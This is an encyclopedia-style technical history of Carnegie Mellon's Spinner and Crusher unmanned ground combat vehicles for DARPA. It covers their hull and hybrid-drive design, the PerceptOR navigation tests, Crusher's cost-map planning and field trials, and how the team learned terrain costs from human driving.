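# Spinner and Crusher: Carnegie Mellon's unmanned ground combat vehicles for DARPA

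## The UGCV and PerceptOR programs and the Spinner vehicle, 2001 to 2005

Spinner and Crusher were large six-wheeled unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) built to cross rough country. A UGV may follow its own software, a human may drive it from a distance (teleoperation), or the two may share the work. Engineers at the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) in Pittsburgh rolled out Spinner in 2003 and Crusher in 2006. NREC is the part of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute that builds working machines for government and industry. The US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded the work. In the university's announcement of Crusher, Watzman and Spice described it as combining Spinner's strength and mobility with software that could drive the vehicle unaided over difficult ground.

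The Army wanted such machines for Future Combat Systems (FCS), its plan to re-equip its ground forces with a network of manned and unmanned vehicles and aircraft. FCS began as a joint study with DARPA in late 1999 and became an official program early the next year. Van Fosson and Fish write in *Role of robotics in ground combat of the future* (2001) that the Army's chief of staff wanted light forces that hit harder and heavy forces that could reach a distant war sooner. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) lists six technologies that the plan depended on, including robotic perception and unmanned ground combat vehicles. DARPA's own FCS budget rose from $61.6 million in fiscal 2001 to $115.2 million in 2002. The Army planned to spend far more later. The trade journalist Courtney Howard put the whole of FCS at $230 billion, including more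 than $24 billion for unmanned systems.

DARPA split the ground-robot problem into two parallel programs. The Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle program (UGCV) would produce a very capable vehicle with no perception. Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR) would develop the sensors and navigation software on ordinary all-terrain vehicles, as Defense Media Network's *UGVs Today* recounts. The split let each group fail and retry without holding up the other, but it also meant nobody would know whether a robot weighing several tons could find its own way across a desert until somebody combined the two programs' work.

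### A combat vehicle without a crew

UGCV started from the question of what a combat vehicle could be if it did not have to carry people. The National Academies' *Review of Current UGV Efforts*, a chapter from a study of Army robotics, lists many limits that disappear with the crew. Designers no longer have to keep shock and vibration within what a human body can tolerate. They can leave out the seats, pedals, steering wheel, windows, heating and cooling, and the protection against gas and fallout. Commanders can weigh a risk against the loss of a vehicle rather than a life. The expected gain was a smaller, lower vehicle, with less of its weight in structure and more available for payload.

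Removing the crew also has disadvantages. A robot controlled by a distant operator or immature software will run into ditches and obstacles that a driver would have seen and avoided, and no one is there to free a jammed wheel or make repairs. The program therefore asked for designs that could withstand a collision with a tree, a wall or a rock, and that could either right themselves after a rollover or keep driving upside down.

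DARPA turned this into targets, which NREC's *Spinner* lists. The vehicle had to:

- run missions of 14 days and travel 450 km without refueling;
- climb obstacles at least 1 m high, cross gaps of 2 m and handle slopes of 35 degrees;
- carry a payload of more than 25% of its gross weight;
- withstand abuse and still stay light.

The endurance target requires less driving than it seems to, because 450 km over 14 days averages only about 32 km a day. The vehicle would be stationary for most of the mission, presumably on watch. The last two targets are hard to meet together, since most ways of toughening a hull add weight, and a heavier hull lowers the payload fraction, the share of total loaded weight that is payload.

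DARPA and the Army funded eight contractors for the UGCV program in February 2001, cut the field to four in November, and picked two finalists on July 1, 2002. In *DARPA FCS unmanned ground vehicle research initiatives*, Fish (2002) counts eleven designs at the start, whereas DARPA counts eight contractors, probably because some firms offered more than one design. Each finalist received $5.5 million to build a prototype and test it over 18 months, according to DARPA's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle Phase II* (2002).

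The two finalists worked in different weight classes, so they were not direct rivals. Team Retarius, led by Lockheed Martin, was to build a three-quarter-ton vehicle for payloads of about 150 kg, with six wheels on suspension arms that could rotate through a full circle. Carnegie Mellon led Team Spinner, which included Boeing, the vehicle engineering firm Timoney and the electronics firm PEI. Its vehicle was to weigh about six tons and carry more than 1,500 kg. Boeing (2002) announced a joint award and advertised the vehicle's hybrid power and flexible payload.

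### How Spinner rolled over and carried on

Spinner got its name from the way it recovered from a rollover, according to Machine Design's *Unmanned combat vehicle*. Its low hull could work either way up, so it could drive on after landing on its back without flipping itself over. The suspension first moved the wheels to the side facing the ground. The payload bay, a large compartment in the middle of the vehicle, then rotated until the cargo, sensors or gun inside pointed the right way again.

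The hybrid-electric power system made this layout easier. An engine generates electricity, batteries store some of it and electric motors drive the vehicle. A conventional truck needs a rigid line of shafts from engine to axles, but electricity travels through cables, so the designers had more freedom to place the heavy parts around a rotating bay. DARPA's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle Prototypes Roll Out* (2003) credits the hybrid systems of both finalists with allowing unusual payload arrangements. The batteries also let a vehicle watch or creep forward for long periods with the engine off.

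In addition to planning for rollovers, the team designed the hull, suspension and wheels to survive running head-on into a tree, a rock or an unseen ditch at speed. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle (UGCV)* describes a sealed hull with liquid cooling and a quiet, cool-running turbine, meant to make the vehicle harder to detect. The Spinners were also to be low enough, and good enough at climbing, to drive on top of one another and stack themselves inside a cargo aircraft, a feature with no equivalent in crewed vehicles.

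NREC wrote the control software. As prime contractor, it also managed more than 30 design studies and trials, assembled the vehicle, and built the braking, cooling, communications and teleoperation systems, according to New Atlas' *Crusher* (2006). It ran the performance tests and built the equipment that recorded and analyzed them, so most of the evidence about how well Spinner worked came from the organization that designed it.

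### Two years of testing

The team unveiled Spinner in Pittsburgh on February 6, 2003, and then spent two years driving it over rough ground. DARPA's test plan progressed from single obstacles in different soils to endurance runs, and included trials of air transport, damage from terrain, and driving with some components not working. In one government-controlled field test, Spinner covered nearly 100 miles of very rough terrain at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Over the whole period it drove hundreds of miles, partly under direct human control and partly under automated guidance. Since UGCV vehicles had no perception, that guidance is very unlikely to have included detecting and avoiding obstacles.

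NREC says Spinner "met or exceeded" every one of DARPA's objectives. The claim is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. NREC's summary repeats the targets without giving measured results. One target, resilience, had no number, so meeting it was a matter of judgment. Spinner covered about 160 km at Yuma, a little over a third of the required range, so that test could have confirmed the range only indirectly, from fuel consumption. Neither NREC nor New Atlas names a part that broke or an obstacle that stopped the vehicle, though two years of deliberate abuse must have broken something. Spinner's engineers presented their field results to the unmanned-vehicle industry in *Initial Field Testing Results from Spinner, a High Mobility Hybrid UGCV* (2003) and in an expanded paper by Bares and Stager (2004).

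The changes NREC made in Crusher, Spinner's successor, are the best public clue to Spinner's weak points, which were evidently its weight, upkeep and front end. According to NREC's *Crusher*, the new vehicle weighed 29% less and was more mobile, more reliable and easier to maintain. New Atlas reports that it also had a new hull and a completely redesigned nose. Larry Jackel, the DARPA manager in charge by 2006, called Spinner an excellent platform but said the Crushers had already beaten it in every respect in their first trials.

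The sources disagree about Spinner's weight, which determines whether it met the payload target. DARPA planned for about six tons and reported seven at the rollout, with a payload of about 4,500 lb. Machine Design gives 16,000 lb. Watzman and Spice put Crusher at 6.5 tons, or 13,000 lb. If that is 29% less than Spinner, Spinner weighed about 18,300 lb. None of the sources makes clear whether its figure includes the payload, so the table shows the payload fraction both ways, taking a ton as 2,000 lb.

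| Source of the weight | Weight | Payload | Fraction if the weight includes payload | Fraction if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, plan of July 2002 | 12,000 lb | 3,300 lb | 28% | 22% |
| DARPA, rollout of February 2003 | 14,000 lb | 4,500 lb | 32% | 24% |
| Machine Design | 16,000 lb | 4,500 lb | 28% | 22% |
| NREC, worked back from Crusher | 18,300 lb | 4,500 lb | 25% (24.6%) | 20% |

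Spinner's payload fraction is comfortably above 25% if the lower published weights include the payload, but below 25% if they don't. At the highest published weight it is below 25% either way, though only just if that weight includes the payload. Prototypes often gain weight as engineers repair and reinforce them, which would explain the increase from six tons to nine. NREC may also have tested Spinner with more than 4,500 lb aboard, in which case the later figures would be higher. The published weights neither confirm nor refute NREC's claim, but they put Spinner close to 25%, well short of the breakthrough in payload fraction that NREC advertises. Retarius, the smaller finalist, looks no better. At the rollout, DARPA put its weight at 1,500 lb and its payload at about 350 lb, a payload fraction of 23% at most.

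### PerceptOR and the flying eye

PerceptOR teams worked on getting robots to detect ditches while Spinner was being developed to survive them. They first developed a perception system for a commercial all-terrain vehicle, then took their robots through two further phases of field tests around the United States. NREC was the only organization to take part in all three phases, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *PerceptOR*.

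The robots drove between map positions called waypoints, choosing their own path from one to the next. They found their way using cameras and ladar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A human supervised by radio and could order an emergency stop if the vehicle was about to do something unsafe. The testers measured how much of the driving the robot did itself, how many waypoints it reached, how often it failed, how fast it went and how much radio traffic it needed (Kelly, Stentz and colleagues, 2006, *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*).

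The most impressive thing about the program is how DARPA ran the tests. Robot demonstrations tend to make the robot look better than it is, because the developers choose the ground, practice on it and tune the software until it works there. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes three safeguards against this. A group independent of the developers ran the experiments. The teams could not rehearse and learned little about a course in advance. The operators did not see the course until testing was over, so they had only what the robot sent back and could not steer from memory. The tests were much harder than Spinner's, although the testers were not independent of DARPA, where Fish and Jackel had both managed robot programs.

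Off-road driving is difficult for a robot partly because the shape of the ground is a poor guide to whether a vehicle can cross it. Tall grass can look like a wall in ladar data, although a heavy vehicle can push through it. Still water can look like level ground. Krotkov and colleagues cite research on separate methods for detecting water, trees, obstacles hidden in foliage, and ditches, which are detected by their heat.

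*Integrated Air/Ground Vehicle System for Semi-Autonomous Off-Road Navigation* (Stentz, Kelly and colleagues, 2002) describes holes and ditches, which roboticists call negative obstacles, as perhaps the worst of these hazards. They are hard to see from a distance. For a sensor 2 m above flat ground, a rock 1 m high and 20 m away fills nearly 3 degrees of the vertical view. A ditch 2 m wide at the same distance fills about half a degree, and the sensor can see only the top 20 cm of its far wall. At 40 m, the rock's angle halves to about 1.4 degrees, while the ditch's falls to roughly a quarter, or 0.14 degrees. A robot that can detect ditches only at close range has to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching one, even on ground that turns out to have none.

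NREC paired its ground robot with a small unmanned helicopter, the "flying eye", which flew ahead and searched for holes and other hazards before the robot's own sensors could detect them. The robot used these reports to avoid whole areas, including dead ends it would otherwise have had to back out of. Its own sensors covered the near and middle distance and checked what the helicopter had found. *Real-Time, Multi-Perspective Perception for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Stentz, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) reports that by the second phase the system combined lasers, cameras and sensors that measured the vehicles' own motion, on the ground and in the air.

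The team eventually wanted the helicopter to take off from a landing bay on the robot's back and return there when the mission called for stealth. While hiding, the robot would lose the aerial view and again have to look for ditches from a height of 2 m.

Krotkov and colleagues base their results on six experiments with 296 runs, which covered 130 km in 110 hours. The average run was about 440 m long and took 22 minutes. Over the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22. Data sent to the robots per unit of distance fell by a factor of 46, while data sent back fell by a factor of 3. Operators came to give far fewer instructions but still received a good deal of what the robot saw, which suggests that they had moved from driving to watching. The 22-fold drop in emergency stops is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many stops per kilometer remained. A drop from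 22 stops per kilometer to one, for example, would still leave a robot that needs supervision.

At the end of the program, the most reliable system typically traveled at only 0.66 m per second and covered 90% of the distance autonomously in desert terrain, which is usually more open than forest. That speed is about half a person's walking pace. Vehicles in RACER, a later DARPA program, reached 25 mph in off-road runs without a driver, according to Army Technology. That top speed is about 17 times the earlier system's typical speed.

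Judging by the PerceptOR figures, the software could not yet drive Spinner's mission unattended, although the vehicle could in principle go where the Army wanted to send it. At 0.66 m per second, 450 km takes nearly eight days of driving without a pause. That fits within the mission's 14 days, but a human would have to help over some 45 km of the route.

The UGCV and PerceptOR programs both finished in 2004, and DARPA combined their best performers in a new program, UGCV PerceptOR Integration (UPI). According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Spinner*, the vehicle's results in the field persuaded DARPA to award NREC the contract, which began with a plan to put PerceptOR's navigation on the Spinner platform.

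## Crusher's design, navigation and field trials, 2005 to 2008

DARPA gave the merged program a narrower task than the 14-day missions it had set for Spinner. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the task as getting a robot safely from one point to another in the least time, through waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart in rough country. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), DARPA said that its aim was an unmanned ground vehicle that works reliably where there are many obstacles, and that it planned to transfer the technology to Future Combat Systems in fiscal 2008.

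The programs were merged because a good vehicle could make up for poor perception, and good perception for a poor vehicle. AFCEA's *Center Builds Robots With More Bang for the Buck* reports that UPI's engineers designed the vehicle, sensors and software together with this in mind. A robot that can climb a 4 ft step doesn't have to detect every 1 ft rock. The software also had to suit the vehicle, because navigation tuned for an all-terrain vehicle would steer a six-ton machine around many obstacles it could drive over.

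NREC started with Spinner. Shortly before Crusher's debut, Spinner drove 26 miles of tough terrain on its own, using eight laser rangefinders and four pairs of stereo cameras, according to *Darpa's Smart, Mean, Off-Road Drone* (2006). UPI needed two more vehicles that could carry a variety of payloads, so NREC built two Crushers.

Carnegie Mellon unveiled Crusher on April 28, 2006. Watzman and Spice report that DARPA and the Army had spent $35 million on UPI by then. Howard, writing after the February 2008 trials, also gives roughly $35 million, presumably repeating the old figure, so the final cost was probably higher.

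The unveiling focused more on the vehicle than on its navigation. Watzman and Spice's claim that Crusher could drive itself was probably based on what Spinner had done, because NREC, in a brochure from the same month, planned to install the latest automation on both vehicles in mid-2006. The university's announcement mentioned Crusher's 18 ft surveillance mast but not its gun mount.

### Hull, wheels and power

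Crusher's hull is a space frame, a cage of high-strength aluminum tubes that meet at titanium joints. A steel skid plate hangs below it on shock mounts, so boulders and tree stumps hit the plate instead of the frame. The nose can push through brush and small trees and absorb larger impacts. The features NREC published for Crusher do not include driving upside down, Spinner's distinctive ability. The designers probably dropped it, which would have saved the weight of a rotating payload bay.

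The suspension allows 30 inches of wheel travel, and the operator can change its stiffness and the hull's height above the ground. Each of the six wheels has an electric motor in its hub. Crusher steers without pivoting its wheels, by driving those on one side faster than those on the other, as a tank does with its tracks. This method, called skid steering, lets it turn on the spot, which helps it get out of dead ends.

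The vehicle weighs 13,200 lb unloaded, or 14,000 lb fully fueled, according to Electronic Design's *Crusher Charges On To The Battlefield* (2006). Its top speed is 26 mph, which it apparently reaches in under seven seconds. NREC's figures put it ahead of all the main mobility targets that DARPA had set for Spinner:

| Measure | DARPA's target for Spinner | NREC's figure for Crusher |
|---|---|---|
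| Step or obstacle | 1 m | more than 1.2 m (4 ft) |
| Gap or trench | 2 m | more than 2.03 m (80 in) |
| Slope | 35 degrees | more than 40 degrees, if the tires grip |
| Payload as a share of loaded weight | more than 25% | 38%, counting armor as payload |

NREC's 8,000 lb maximum overstates Crusher's useful load because it includes armor, and a combat vehicle would need some. If the armor weighed more than 2,700 lb, the share left for useful load would fall below 25%. Even so, Crusher could carry more than the 4,500 lb published for the heavier Spinner. The mobility figures date from the month of the unveiling, before the long field trials, so they describe what NREC expected or had found in early tests.

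The hybrid drive let a fairly small engine move all this weight. The six motors could together deliver 210 kW continuously, but the generator, driven by a Volkswagen Jetta's turbo diesel, produced only 58 kW. At full motor power, the battery had to supply the other 152 kW. It stored 18.7 kWh, enough for a little over seven minutes, ignoring losses. After that, the motors had only 58 kW, just over a quarter of their rating. If Crusher then parked, the generator would need about 20 minutes to recharge the battery.

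Seven minutes of full power is enough for most purposes, because a vehicle needs it only in bursts. On the generator alone, a fully fueled Crusher could climb a 40-degree slope at about 3 mph, ignoring losses and the drag of soft ground. With the motors at full power, it could climb the same slope at nearly 12 mph for about 1.4 miles before the battery ran out. On the battery alone, Crusher could drive silently for several miles.

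The computer that controlled the motors and other machinery was modest even for 2006, with a 700 MHz Pentium 3 processor and 256 MB of memory. Electronic Design reports that the team bought it off the shelf, although a custom machine would have been cheaper, so that the engineers could concentrate on integration and testing.

### Why the robot needs costs

*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) explains why the simplest way to connect a robot's perception to its steering fails in the wild. That method labels every patch of ground as passable or impassable and takes the shortest passable route. Slopes, ditches, small rocks and bushes are mostly passable, but some are much worse than others. A robot that labels bushes as passable plows through them to save a meter, while one that labels them as impassable makes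 a long detour around a hedge it could have flattened.

Crusher's software instead used a cost function, a rule that turns the measured features of a patch of ground into one number, which is higher for ground the robot should avoid. A cost map is a grid of the terrain that holds this number for each cell. The cost of a route is the sum of the numbers along it, and the robot searches for the lowest-cost route.

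Suppose open ground costs 1 per meter and the robot has two routes to a waypoint. The direct route is 40 m long, including 10 m of bushes, and the detour is 60 m of open ground, which costs 60. The direct route costs 30 for its open ground plus the cost of 10 m of bushes. If bushes cost 2 per meter, the direct route totals 50 and the robot drives through them. If they cost 4, it totals 70 and the robot takes the detour. The two routes are equal when bushes cost 3 per meter.

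Crusher's choice of route depended on the numbers assigned to different terrain. For example, its engineers had to decide how much dense vegetation the robot should push through to avoid a small ditch. They couldn't decide this from the chance of getting stuck alone, because a robot that minimized only that risk would never accept a little danger to save a lot of time, fuel or distance. Silver and colleagues point out that people drive well off-road but are bad at explaining their preferences. NREC's engineers set the numbers by hand at first, and later had software learn them from human driving.

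### From satellite image to steering

Planning began before Crusher moved, with software that extracted features from satellite or aerial images and aerial ladar. The software converted these features into a prior cost map of the whole area, which could cover hundreds of square kilometers. PerceptOR's helicopter had scouted just ahead of its robot, but Crusher's map came from data gathered earlier, so it could not show a tree that had fallen since.

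During a run, Crusher measured the ground nearby with ladar and cameras. Howard describes four laser rangefinders at the front and one at the back, which covered roughly 20 to 30 m, and another on top. He gives the top one's range as 60 to 70 feet but probably meant meters, since 60 feet would be no farther than the others reached. Crusher could use its cameras to identify what objects were made of at up to 70 m.

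The software turned these measurements into features for each patch of ground. Those described in Silver and colleagues' paper include the height of the tallest object, whether the patch contains something solid, and how densely matter fills the space at wheel height, at hull height and above the vehicle. Density helps to separate grass from rock because many laser pulses pass between blades of grass but none pass through a boulder. AFCEA reports that the engineers also added color data to tell tall grass from a solid wall.

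Two modules then calculated costs from the sensor measurements. The near-range module produced a detailed cost map out to 20 m, and the far-range module produced a coarser one out to 60 m. Crusher covers 20 m in a little over six seconds at 7 mph and in less than two seconds at its top speed. With only the near-range map, a fast-moving robot would have to swerve or brake hard for anything it found.

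Distant ground is harder to judge because fewer laser pulses land on it and each camera pixel covers more of it. Crusher's far-range module learned to interpret this ground from the near-range module's assessments, a technique called near-to-far learning. *Improving Robot Navigation Through Self-Supervised Online Learning* (Sofman, Ratliff and colleagues, 2006) reports field tests of the technique. The software stores how a patch looks from far away, and when the robot gets close, the near-range module calculates how hard the patch is to cross. The stored view and the calculated difficulty form one training example, and the robot collects more as it drives, without human labeling. If a certain shade of green at 50 m repeatedly turns out to be easily crossed grass, the far-range module starts to rate that shade as easy to cross.

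Sofman and colleagues also used the method with satellite and aerial data to make prior cost maps and to detect when those data were misaligned with the robot's estimated position. The technique saved a great deal of work on Crusher because the far-range module adapted automatically whenever engineers changed the near-range costs. However, it also copied any mistakes in those costs, and it may have been unable to correct some of its own errors. If the far-range module wrongly gave a meadow a high cost, the robot would tend to avoid the meadow and might never get close enough to correct the error.

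The software then fused the prior map with the onboard costs into a single map. This let Crusher plan all the way to its goal, even though most of the route was out of sensor range. With the next waypoint 1,000 m away, the sensors covered at most the first 6% of the straight line to it, and the prior map covered the rest. On one course, Silver and colleagues recorded an average speed of 2.3 m per second with a prior map and 1.65 without one.

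A planner called Field D* searched the fused map for the best route to the goal. It suits a moving robot because it can repair an existing route when part of the map changes, instead of starting the search again. Simple grid planners produce zigzag routes because they connect only the centers of neighboring cells, while Field D* routes can cross cells at any angle.

Field D* did not account for how Crusher could move, so a local planner made the final choice of motion. It considered a limited set of motions possible from the vehicle's current position and speed. For each one, it added the cost of the ground covered to the cost of the Field D* route from the end of the motion to the goal. Crusher began the motion with the lowest total but seldom finished it, because the planner repeated the calculation several times a second, according to NREC's *Off-Road Autonomy*.

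The local planner looked only a short way ahead and tried few options each time, so it could miss a clever maneuver. But together its short decisions produced fairly complex driving. In a February 2008 demonstration, Crusher came to a steep ledge, searched for an easier place to cross, and turned around to get back on course.

### The field trials

NREC planned field trials every quarter, but AFCEA reports that the team went out about three times a year, to sites such as Fort Carson in Colorado and Fort Bliss in Texas. Each trial lasted two weeks, with 15-hour days. The engineers switched components on and off between runs to see which ones helped, and had to meet a set of measures from DARPA. Over the program, NREC tried to get the vehicle to drive faster, over harder ground, with fewer interventions.

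Courses were up to 20 km long, with waypoints 200 to 1,000 m apart. Crusher drove more than 600 km in sponsor-monitored runs using learned prior maps alone, and hundreds more in other tests, compared with a total of 130 km in PerceptOR's reported experiments. However, NREC's researchers appear to have run these trials themselves, whereas an independent group ran PerceptOR's.

Crusher was also much faster. In February 2008, soldiers at Fort Bliss supervised it as it crossed 26 miles of desert with gullies, vegetation and rock piles up to about 4 ft high, at a median speed of 7 mph. That is nearly five times the typical speed of PerceptOR's most reliable system, though the courses were different. Crusher could keep going after hitting things that would have stopped an all-terrain vehicle, so the gain isn't due to software alone. The soldiers could have driven it remotely, but they preferred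 to watch the sensor images while it drove itself.

NREC's best-known result is that Crusher could drive an average of 12 km before needing human help, even on the most complex terrain. The figure comes from NREC itself, which built the vehicle and does not give the number of runs, the speed, or what counted as help. At that rate, Spinner's planned 450 km mission would need about 38 interventions, or roughly three a day over two weeks. One operator could easily handle that, and might look after several vehicles.

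The sponsors' public statements provide little to check it against. DARPA's budget document describes the program's aims and its use of the two Crushers but gives no results. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said that Crusher defined the state of the art, but Electronic Design printed that remark in June 2006, before the experiments planned for Fort Carson that summer. Thomas Killion, the Army's senior official for research and technology, spoke of a glimpse into the future and gave no numbers.

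Silver and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the 12 km figure, and the result is less favorable. In one series of 295 short runs with hand-set costs, Crusher covered about 39 km and averaged 0.027 safety stops per run. That works out to eight stops, or one roughly every 5 km, not counting any other kind of help. With so few stops, the true rate could easily be half or twice as high, and the ground may have been unusually hard. Still, the 12 km figure looks more like a good result under favorable conditions than what Crusher would do everywhere.

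Spinner's 26-mile (42 km) run also shows that a single drive proves little. If interventions came at random, on average every 12 km, a robot would have about a 3% chance of covering 42 km without one. Spinner's software was older than the version behind NREC's claim, so Spinner was either very lucky or, more likely, driving on easier ground.

NREC also tested how Crusher coped with limited radio bandwidth and limited GPS, conditions that an enemy might create. Losing GPS is a serious problem for this design because the waypoints are GPS positions and the robot must know where it is to use the prior map. An error of 5 m could put a known ditch on the wrong side of a track. Limited bandwidth matters most in teleoperation, when the operator depends on live video. For research on remote driving, the team gave Crusher five color cameras with a combined view of 200 degrees and sent the video through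 a kilometer of optical fiber, which would be impractical in combat. NREC's public accounts list the bandwidth and GPS tests but not their results.

### Ditches under plants and rocks in grass

By 2008 the engineers regarded ordinary rocks and trees as a mostly solved problem, but vegetation that hid hazards was still difficult. Tony Stentz, who worked on Crusher's autonomy, told Howard that the onboard sensors could not detect a ditch with plants growing over it or a rock inside very tall grass. Ladar and cameras measure the plants rather than the hazard behind or beneath them.

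A better cost function cannot fix this, because a rock hidden in tall grass never shows up in the features that the function uses. Teaching Crusher that grass is easy to cross makes the problem worse. A robot that treats all tall grass as an obstacle will never hit a hidden rock, but it will also take long detours or get stuck in a meadow. Crusher drove through the grass and relied on its nose, suspension and skid plate to survive what the sensors had missed. A lighter robot with the same software would have had to slow down or go around.

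## How Crusher learned terrain preferences from human driving, 2006 to 2010

Crusher's engineers spent more than three years tuning its onboard cost function by hand. Silver and colleagues counted 145 changes to the function's structure and more than 300 to its parameters in the project's version-control logs, or about three a week. The engineers tried many more changes on recorded data or on the vehicle, but the logs include only the ones they kept.

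The work took so long because the software described each patch of ground with dozens of features, many of which, such as a bluish tint, have no obvious connection to how difficult or dangerous the ground is. A change that improved the driving at a new site could make it worse at an old one, and every new or modified feature required more tuning. When Crusher drove over something it should have avoided, the engineers could not easily tell whether the sensors, the planner or the costs were to blame. Silver (2010), in his thesis *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, concluded that hand tuning seldom gives the best result except in the simplest settings.

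Other ways to reduce the work had drawbacks. A classifier can learn to recognize bushes, rocks and grass from labeled examples, but someone still has to decide how strongly the robot should avoid each. A robot can learn from its own mishaps, but it has to hit obstacles such as trees to learn that they are solid. It can also copy a human's steering directly, as ALVINN did in 1989 with a neural network that turned images of the road into steering angles. Direct copying works well for following roads but poorly for reaching a waypoint a kilometer away, because the correct steering angle then depends on what lies far ahead.

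Silver, Bagnell and Stentz kept Crusher's planners and had the software learn only the costs. A human demonstrates a route, and the software searches for costs that would lead the planner to choose the same route. The human needs a sense of how the robot should drive, but no knowledge of the sensors or the planner.

### Making the human's route win

The method builds on maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell set out in *Learning to Search*. In its simplest form, the cost of a patch of ground is a weighted sum of its features, so the cost of a route P is:

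cost(P) = w · F(P)

Here F(P) lists how much of each feature the route meets in total, and w lists the weights. Learning means finding w.

The human's route should have a total cost no higher than that of any alternative between the same two points. This condition isn't enough by itself, because weights of zero satisfy it by giving every route zero cost. The software therefore requires the human's route to have a lower cost than each alternative by a margin, which is small for an alternative that follows almost the same path and large for one that goes somewhere else entirely. The simplest margin is the number of patches on the alternative that lie off the human's route. The formula printed in Silver and colleagues' paper reverses this definition, but their explanation agrees with Ratliff and colleagues' version.

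Even a small map has far too many routes to check one by one, so the software compares the human's route with only its strongest competitor. If the human's route beats that one by the required margin, it beats all the others too. To find the competitor, the software subtracts 1 from the cost of every patch off the human's route and runs the planner on the altered map. The subtraction gives wrong routes a lower cost in training than they will have in the field, so the weights have to favor the human's route by enough to make up the difference.

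The software then compares the two routes and corrects the weights:

new w = w + step × [F(planner's route) − F(human's route)]

The software raises a feature's weight if the planner's route crosses the feature more often than the human's route does, and lowers the weight if it crosses the feature less often. The software then plans again with the new weights.

Suppose a human crosses 6 cells of grass to get around some bushes, while the planner takes a shorter route across 2 cells of grass and 2 of bush. Both weights start at 1, the step is 0.1, and there is no margin. The planner's route has 4 fewer cells of grass and 2 more of bush than the human's, so each update lowers the grass weight by 0.4 and raises the bush weight by 0.2.

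| | Grass weight | Bush weight | Cost of human's route | Cost of planner's shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| After one update | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| After two updates | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The first update gives the shortcut and the human's route equal scores. If the planner still picks the shortcut, the second update gives the human's route a much better score. The planner then switches to that route, and the corrections stop because the planner's route matches the human's.

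With a margin, the corrections would continue. If the shortcut shares no cells with the human's route, the human's route has to cost 4 less than the shortcut, and so far it costs only 2 less. A third update would lower the grass weight to −0.2. Negative costs would let a planner reduce a route's total cost by adding loops, so the software resets any negative weight to a small positive value.

The full method also favors small weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the gap between any two routes without changing which one the planner prefers, so the software could otherwise meet any margin by inflating them. Because no set of weights reproduces human driving perfectly, the method allows the human's route to fall short of the margin but favors smaller shortfalls.

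### LEARCH

LEARCH, short for "learning to search", can express rules that a weighted sum cannot, such as "dense vegetation matters only if there is something solid in it". It starts with a cost of 1 everywhere. In each round, the software plans a route for every example and compares it with the human's. It assigns +1 to the kinds of ground that the planner's routes visit more often than the human's, and −1 to those they visit less often. It then fits a simple function to these values, so that the correction also applies to similar ground that neither route touched.

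Finally, the software multiplies the old cost by e raised to the product of the step size and the fitted function. Where the function equals 1 and the step size is 0.1, the cost rises by about 10.5% each round, and ten rounds multiply it by about 2.7.

Multiplying keeps every cost positive and allows a much wider range of costs than adding does. Ratliff and colleagues compared the two approaches on a satellite image, using only blurred copies of its gray levels as features. The additive version gave such similar costs to all the ground that the planner took the shortest path. The multiplicative version reproduced the expert's preferences on new ground within six rounds.

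Crusher had to recalculate its costs constantly as it drove, so the team mostly used linear functions, which are quick to evaluate. When training stalled, the software fitted a small decision tree and added its output as a new feature. A few trees brought the planned routes closer to human driving that the software had not trained on, but too many made the match worse because they fitted quirks of the training examples.

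Some earlier methods treated all the ground beside a human's track as bad. LEARCH raises the cost only of ground that the planner would otherwise have used, and it lowers costs along the human's route only until the planner would choose that route. The resulting cost map depends on what the human chooses to demonstrate. Ratliff and colleagues drew three sets of example routes, and each produced a different cost map. One set kept the distance short, one followed roads and one stayed near trees.

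### Learning from imperfect drivers

People often drive slightly farther than they need to. Suppose a driver swings wide around a rock and covers 60 m of uniform grass where 50 m would have done. No cost for grass can give the longer route a lower total cost, but the update still lowers the cost of grass in every round. That undermines other examples in which the human avoided grass for good reason. The team addressed this by giving the planner's route and the human's route equal total weight in each correction, so that the two cancel out on uniform ground. In one illustration, this raised the learned cost of grass by about 12%.

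Smaller errors needed a different treatment. If a driver passed slightly too close to some trees, the software would learn too low a penalty for trees. It therefore treated the driver's track as a corridor and used the lowest-penalty route inside it as the example. In one case this tripled the learned penalty for trees. A narrow corridor improved the results, but a wide one removed real preferences along with the errors.

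Onboard sensors add another problem because they reveal the ground gradually. The software therefore treats each moment of a recorded drive as a separate example, in which the planner should choose the route the human went on to drive, given what the sensors had measured by then. Only ground the sensors had already covered affects the correction.

However, drivers don't always follow the path they intended. A driver may head straight on, discover a dead end and turn away. In the recording, the driver seems to have decided to swerve for no reason just before discovering the dead end. To find such moments, the software fits an unusually flexible cost function to a single drive and discards the moments that still don't fit.

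Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2011) tested this filter on one drive and removed about 10% of it, as reported in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*. Validation loss measures how much the planned routes differ from human routes kept out of training, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst. It fell only from 0.596 to 0.582, so the filter helped a little at most.

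### Learned maps from satellite images

The team first used LEARCH on overhead data, where an expert can easily give an example by drawing a route on a satellite image. In a timed comparison on a 2 km² site, drawing routes took 12 minutes. The manual method took 60 minutes, 40 to label terrain for a classifier and 20 to choose a cost for each terrain type. The learned map was also better, with a validation loss of 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the manual map.

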